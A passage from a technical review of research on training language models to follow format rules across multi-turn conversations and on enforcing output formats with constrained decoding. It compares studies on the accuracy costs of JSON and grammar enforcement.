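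The *Rufus-Air* recipe directly trains the model to follow instructions across several turns. Before its instruction-following stage, the model did not follow instructions as well in conversation as it did in single prompts. It scored 90.5 on IFEval and 63.8 on IFBench, but only 31.1 on Multi-challenge, which tests instruction following over several turns.

The developers therefore combined their single-turn prompts with 13,000 conversations averaging 6.1 turns. A language model played the user, adding instructions, revising earlier ones and introducing distractions to make the assistant fail. Some conversations began with a system prompt, and the assistant had to follow its rules throughout, even when the user challenged them. The model being trained wrote only the final answer and received a reward only if that answer met every requirement.

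| Benchmark | Before the stage | After the stage |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| Multi-challenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 45.5 | 62.9 |

AdvancedIF includes prompts that test obedience to system prompts. The gains suggest that developers can improve obedience in conversation without reducing single-turn obedience. The mixture in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment did the same. Because the developers trained on both data sets together, the results don't show how much the conversations contributed or how well obedience to system-prompt rules held up on its own.

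### Rules that fade and rules that linger

*SEQUOR* (2026) found that models' obedience to a single constraint given in the first turn declined steadily over 50-turn conversations. Obedience was lower with several constraints, particularly when the user introduced them one by one instead of all at once.

In an example from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), the user required at turn 8 that every response be a numbered list of exactly three items. At turn 14, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened with "Of course!" and added a comment about individual circumstances. A reader might not mind, but a program expecting only the list would reject the answer.

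When users change or withdraw a format rule during a conversation, the model must stop following the old one. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) tested models in conversations of four to eight turns, where users added, changed and withdrew format rules. They measured the share of active rules that the model obeyed and the share of withdrawn or replaced rules that it still followed. The second measure leaves out rules that answers often satisfy by accident. For example, about 95% of ordinary answers already obeyed a ban on a particular word, so avoiding the word after the ban was withdrawn would be weak evidence that the model was still following the rule.

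Without extra training, Llama 3.1 8B obeyed 88.7% of active rules on the first turn and 65.3% on the eighth. Varshney and Yadav first tried SFT on single-turn constraints, then developed a method with three stages:

1. The model learns to follow single-turn constraints, to list a conversation's active and withdrawn rules, and to answer with the correct list in view.
2. It generates lists and answers for new conversations, and SFT uses only the turns with a correct list, full obedience to active rules and no use of withdrawn ones.
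3. DPO trains the model to prefer answers that pass these checks over answers that follow a withdrawn rule. A minority of the pairs use a broken active rule instead.

The table shows results on conversations that include six kinds of constraint absent from training:

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Active rules obeyed | Withdrawn rules still followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 13.0% |
| SFT on single-turn constraints | 84.7% | 16.4% |
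| First two stages | 85.3% | 24.6% |
| All three stages | 83.4% | 9.4% |

Single-turn practice made the model more obedient to active format rules. It also seems to have made the model more likely to keep applying a format after the user had cancelled it, which is a form of over-generalising. The increase in this error is small and the uncertainty ranges overlap, but the first two stages of the conversation training produced a much larger increase.

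After the second stage, the model listed the current rules correctly on 92% of turns in conversations with familiar constraints, yet it often followed withdrawn rules anyway, so the failure did not come from losing track of which rules applied. SFT had shown it only good answers. DPO added examples of the mistake to avoid, and just 59 training steps cut the rate of following withdrawn rules by more than half. When the researchers used only DPO pairs about active rules, the rate instead rose further, to 28.4%, so the pairs had to cover withdrawn rules specifically.

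When each request to the untrained model, Llama, included an accurate list of active rules, it obeyed 87.7% of them. When the list also named the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, the share of withdrawn rules that the model followed rose to 38.0%. A system prompt that lists cancelled formats may therefore lead a model to use them again.

The full method reduced strict accuracy on IFEval from 72.5% to 66.0%, and accuracy on the third turn of Multi-IF, where constraints only accumulate, from 40.0% to 33.6%. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones restored most of the lost accuracy, but the model then followed withdrawn rules about as often as before training. Varshney and Yadav did not test whether mixing in general instructions would avoid this trade-off.

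The benefit also shrank when the wording and tasks changed. The share of conversations the model handled without any error rose by 27.9 points with familiar constraints and phrasings, but by only 9.7 points with new phrasings and tasks. Because the phrasings and tasks changed together, the results don't show how much of the difference came from wording alone.

### From casual training prompts to rigid specifications

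In IFEval++, ordinary rephrasing lowered compliance the least, while extra constraints and new numbers lowered it more. For exact counts, an awkward exclusion could lower compliance by 30 points. Llama's obedience to active rules fell by 23 points over eight turns, although later turns could also have more rules to obey. The studies use different models, constraints and measures, so these figures can't be used to rank the changes in general.

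None of these experiments trained a model on casual wording and then tested it on rigid specifications with everything else held constant. Such a test would have to make the wording more casual without making the request less strict. "Give me five bullets, nothing else" is casual but as strict as a formal specification, while "a few bullets would be nice" is also less exact about the number of bullets.

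The closest evidence comes from a training comparison by Dong and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT for 312 steps on either Alpaca, a set of general instructions largely unrelated to IFEval++, or new cousin prompts derived from IFEval. Training on cousin prompts steadily raised the share of groups in which the model passed all ten prompts, to above 45% after 200 steps, while training on Alpaca slightly lowered it.

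The comparison favours training on prompts close to the deployment prompts, but it can't isolate the effect of making prompts looser or more casual. The cousin prompts came from the same originals as the test prompts, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates. The answers also differed, because those for the cousin prompts came from Llama 3.3 70B and had passed a selection step. The model may therefore have learned as much from better answers as from more relevant prompts.

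## Can the format be enforced at deployment instead, and at what cost?

Instead of relying on training, a developer can enforce a strict format with constrained decoding, in which software blocks tokens that would break the format while the model writes. This works well for layouts such as JSON, but researchers disagree about whether it makes the answers worse.

### How constrained decoding works

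The developer first supplies a grammar, which is a set of rules defining the legal outputs, or a schema, which lists the fields of a JSON object and the type of value each one takes. Each token then goes through four steps:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, as usual.
2. The software works out which tokens could continue the text toward a legal output.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
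4. It divides each remaining probability by their total, *Z*, so that they add up to 1 again. The next token comes from this new distribution.

Suppose a program reads receipts and expects `{"price": 4.98}`, with the price as a number. The model has written `{"price": ` and gives these probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Model's probability | Legal? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
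| A quotation mark | 0.70 | No | 0 |
| 4 | 0.24 | Yes | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.06 | Yes | 0.20 |

Here *Z* is 0.30. Without the mask, the model would probably write "4.98" in quotation marks, which a program reads as text. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found this kind of mistake in two of five small models. Both gave the correct numbers once the schema ruled out text.

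Enforcing a format at deployment usually adds a modest amount of computation. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) found that generation took 1.05 to 1.27 times as long when vLLM, a widely used program for running models, enforced JSON on two models. Verma had expected it to take at least twice as long, based on older estimates.

### What a grammar guarantees

Across Chavan's 14 tasks, 100% of outputs from all five models matched the schema with constrained decoding, compared with 79% to 100%, depending on the model, without it. Constrained decoding guarantees a match only for finished outputs, since an answer that reaches its length limit may stop before the closing bracket.

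For the cycling prompt, a grammar could require exactly five bullets and rule out an introduction, but it would not make the bullets true, useful or distinct. A grammar could also end a summary after exactly 50 words, but blocking tokens does not help the model plan its text, so the summary might break off mid-sentence or end in padding.

Several experiments show this gap between legal and correct output. One of Chavan's tasks required a web search and an email. The smallest model requested only the search, which the schema allowed because it set a minimum of one action. Another model requested both, but its email body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a grammar guarantees well-formed JSON for business process diagrams, but a diagram can still contain connections that the notation forbids.

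Verma tested function calls, in which a model names a software function and supplies its inputs. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B wrote valid calls every time without enforcement, and enforcing the schema did not change how often their calls were correct (55.5% and 54.5%). For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%.

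### Does the loss come from the request or the grammar?

Constrained decoding normally combines a prompt that asks for a format with software that enforces it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of each separately. They tested six open models and four commercial ones on maths, science, logic and writing, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. On the three reasoning tests, the open models averaged 61.5% with no required format, 57.3% when the prompt asked for one and 55.7% when a grammar also enforced it. By these averages, the request lowered scores by 4.2 points and the grammar by another 1.6.

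Of 72 combinations of model, test and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. The request alone produced the effect in 36 of them, and in the other three the loss appeared only with the grammar. Adding examples or a description of the schema to the instructions left most of the loss in place.

Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, scored no lower on average when prompted to use a format. But GPT-5.4-nano's maths score fell by 59 points when a grammar enforced XML, compared with under three points when it was only prompted to use XML. Under the grammar, it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged. Lee and colleagues think its training on structured output focused on JSON and did not carry over to other grammars.

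Verma found nearly the opposite split on 200 school maths problems from GSM8K:

| Model | No format | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

The request improved two models' scores and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. The grammar then lowered the three scores by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points, although noise makes the 4.4-point figure less reliable.

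In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) offers a third explanation, that a required format leaves a model less room to reason. Fan compared three prompts on 100 competition maths problems. The first asked for step-by-step reasoning, the second gave detailed instructions for an analysis in prose, and the third asked for the same analysis in a large JSON schema. The prose version separates the effect of JSON from that of a longer, more demanding prompt.

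| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | Large JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Much of Haiku's drop in score came from running out of tokens. Nearly half of its JSON answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens, and raising the limit to 8,192 brought its score back to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit and gained almost nothing from a higher one, so its drop must have another cause.

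The size of the schema mattered too. GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3% with a schema that had one field for reasoning, but 36.3% with the large one. It did worst, at 10%, when the interface forced it to answer through a function call, where it wrote only the function's inputs without any working. Fan did not test grammars that mask tokens, so these results concern requests and commercial interfaces.

Sonnet's stability is less certain than it appears from the table. In two later runs with the large schema, it scored only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes these low scores to a change in the provider's service, because Sonnet's other scores held steady.

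### How far the results can be reconciled

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking cannot lower accuracy under certain conditions. The prompt and any reasoning before the answer must stay the same, the grammar must allow the correct answer, and only answers in the required format may count as correct. If the correct answer has *T* tokens, then:

probability with the mask = probability without it / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

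Each *Z* is the share of probability on legal tokens at that step. Since *Z* is at most 1, dividing by it never lowers the result. In the receipt example, dividing by 0.30 raises the probability of the correct first digit from 0.24 to 0.80.

The condition about scoring explains much of the dispute. Suppose a prompt asks for JSON, and out of 100 answers, 70 work through the problem in prose and get it right. The other 30 start directly with JSON, and only 5 of those are right. A grammar that allows only JSON removes the 70 prose answers, leaving a model that is right 5 times in 30:

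| Scoring | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Any correct answer counts | 75% | 17% |
| Only correct JSON counts | 5% | 17% |

The same grammar does great damage under the first rule and helps under the second. Lee and colleagues used the first rule because they wanted to measure reasoning separately from format. Nguyen and colleagues used the second, and rejected even valid JSON if it was inside a Markdown code block. On GSM8K, enforcement raised Llama 3 8B's score from 42.1% to 71.8% and Qwen3-8B's from 56.7% to 90.9%. Without enforcement, a program could read only 58.7% of Llama's outputs and 62.6% of Qwen's. About 72% and 91% of those readable outputs were correct, almost the same as with enforcement, so the grammar had made more answers readable without making the models better at maths.

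The made-up example also suggests why the request seems to cause the loss in one experiment and the grammar in another. A model that follows a request for JSON may shorten its reasoning immediately, so accuracy falls before any grammar is enforced. If the model reasons in prose despite the request, accuracy falls only when the grammar blocks that reasoning. This could explain Llama's 25-point drop in Verma's test, but Verma does not release the prompts or outputs needed to check. It also can't be the full explanation, because Lee and colleagues found that models that often broke the requested format lost as much accuracy as those that followed it.

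The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are easier to reconcile. Its score did not drop in Lee and colleagues' tests but fell 36 points in Fan's. Lee and colleagues used short schemas, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and allowed 8,192 tokens. When Fan used a similarly short schema, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above its step-by-step score in the same set of runs.

Task difficulty also matters. None of Fan's four models lost more than four points with JSON on GSM8K, which Verma also used. Token limits can distort these comparisons in either direction. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% without a format because its reasoning mode was on and used up the token limit before it reached an answer.

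*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a result that remains hard to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries, and every output matched the schema with or without enforcement. But the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% under enforcement. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

Masking illegal tokens should not change an output that is already legal if the model always picks its most probable token, because each token it picks survives the mask and remains the most probable. Where the output did change, either the prompts or settings differed, or the grammar was narrower than the validity check, for example because it fixed the order of the fields. A developer can't assume that a schema is harmless just because the model's unconstrained output already satisfies it.

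In Ray's larger test of three small models, enforcement raised validity from 61.5% to 100% and cut correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. But the share of outputs that were both correct and usable by a program fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers produced without enforcement were in broken JSON. In practice, enforcement mainly made failures harder to notice, since a program can reject broken JSON and try again but will accept a wrong answer in valid JSON.

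Model size alone doesn't predict how enforcement will affect accuracy. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), enforcement raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but cut the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B, a far larger model, from 92.5% to 35.0%. A developer therefore has to test the chosen model with the exact schema and check that its answers are correct as well as valid.

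### Answering first and formatting second

If the loss comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, separating them should help. Lee and colleagues had each model answer in one call, with no mention of a format, and then rewrite the answer in the required format in a second. Compared with doing both at once, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and reduced it in two. The average gain was 6.8 points, but the method required an extra call and about twice as many tokens.

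Turning on a model's reasoning mode, which generates reasoning before the formatted answer, improved 43 combinations but worsened 11. On writing tasks, using a second call to convert the finished text recovered only part of the loss. Qwen3-8B's quality score fell by 13.7 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX and by 6.1 when it converted a finished text.

A single call can also combine free reasoning with an enforced format. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and the grammar applies only after that. The trigger can be the token that normally ends an answer, so the model finishes its reasoning before the software makes it add the JSON.

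In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen and colleagues compared these arrangements on a simple task, joining the last letters of four names. Enforcement was on in every column, and the grammar also required exactly four letters:

| Model | Reasoning inside the JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON in the same call | Free reasoning, then a second model converts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 71.0% | 71.3% |
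| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.8% | 65.2% | 68.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.8% | 56.6% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 76.4% | 73.5% |

Free reasoning helped the first three models, and it helped Llama enormously, but Qwen3-8B did slightly better with everything inside the JSON. The single-call version added fewer than 15 tokens.

The four-letter rule shows that enforcing an exact count in the decoder can help when the model has already written the right content. One model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday". With the rule on, it wrote "aady". For Llama in the single-call version, adding this rule to the plain JSON grammar raised accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%. A 50-word summary is different, because no earlier text determines which 50 words to use.

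*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) explains the benefit of a free draft in terms of *Z*. It uses log(1/*Z*) to measure how far masking distorts the model's choice of the next token. In the receipt example, *Z* is 0.30 and the distortion is about 1.2. If a draft containing the price makes a number more likely to come next, *Z* might rise to 0.90. The distortion would then fall to about 0.1, because the same grammar would block much less of the model's probability.

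Fan's version put both phases in one prompt, without a grammar. It raised Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%, recovering 80% and 87% of what they had lost to the large schema. Some of the gain may come from the new instructions, because GPT-4o scored higher with them than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

### What this implies for loosened training prompts

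A model trained on loose prompts may need only a reliable final conversion step if a program can impose the format on finished content. The model could write its usual answer, including the introduction, and a second step would move the content into the required fields. Developers could then apply strict training, such as IF-RLVR, only to the converter, or use a grammar instead. This is an inference from how well conversion works for existing models, because none of these experiments compared models trained on loose and strict prompts.

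On the cycling prompt, a converter can easily drop an opening sentence from the free answer. But if that answer has six bullets of 20 words each, the converter must choose which advantage to leave out and shorten the rest, so it has to follow the count and length limits itself. Conversion therefore makes up for loose training on layout much better than for loose training on length or content.

A grammar doesn't make up for a loose deployment prompt either. Lee and colleagues left out the condition that used a grammar without mentioning the format in the prompt, because it produced incoherent output. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) also describes the loss of quality as especially severe when the prompt says too little about the task. In its example, a model is about to call something a "great" or "huge" success, but the grammar allows neither word. The most probable allowed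 word is "real", which leads to "real disaster". Every word is allowed, but the phrase means the opposite of what the model would have written without the mask.

One remedy is to train the model with the grammar constraint switched on. The model writes several outputs that the grammar allows for each input, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them without the constraint. The score is higher when the output is probable given the input and when the input is easy to reconstruct from the output. The training doesn't need reference answers. In tests on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, it raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over ordinary constrained decoding across three tasks: translating English into written sign-language notation, classifying scientific papers, and finding names in text. All three tasks draw their outputs from fixed vocabularies, so the gains may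 not carry over to formats that contain free text.
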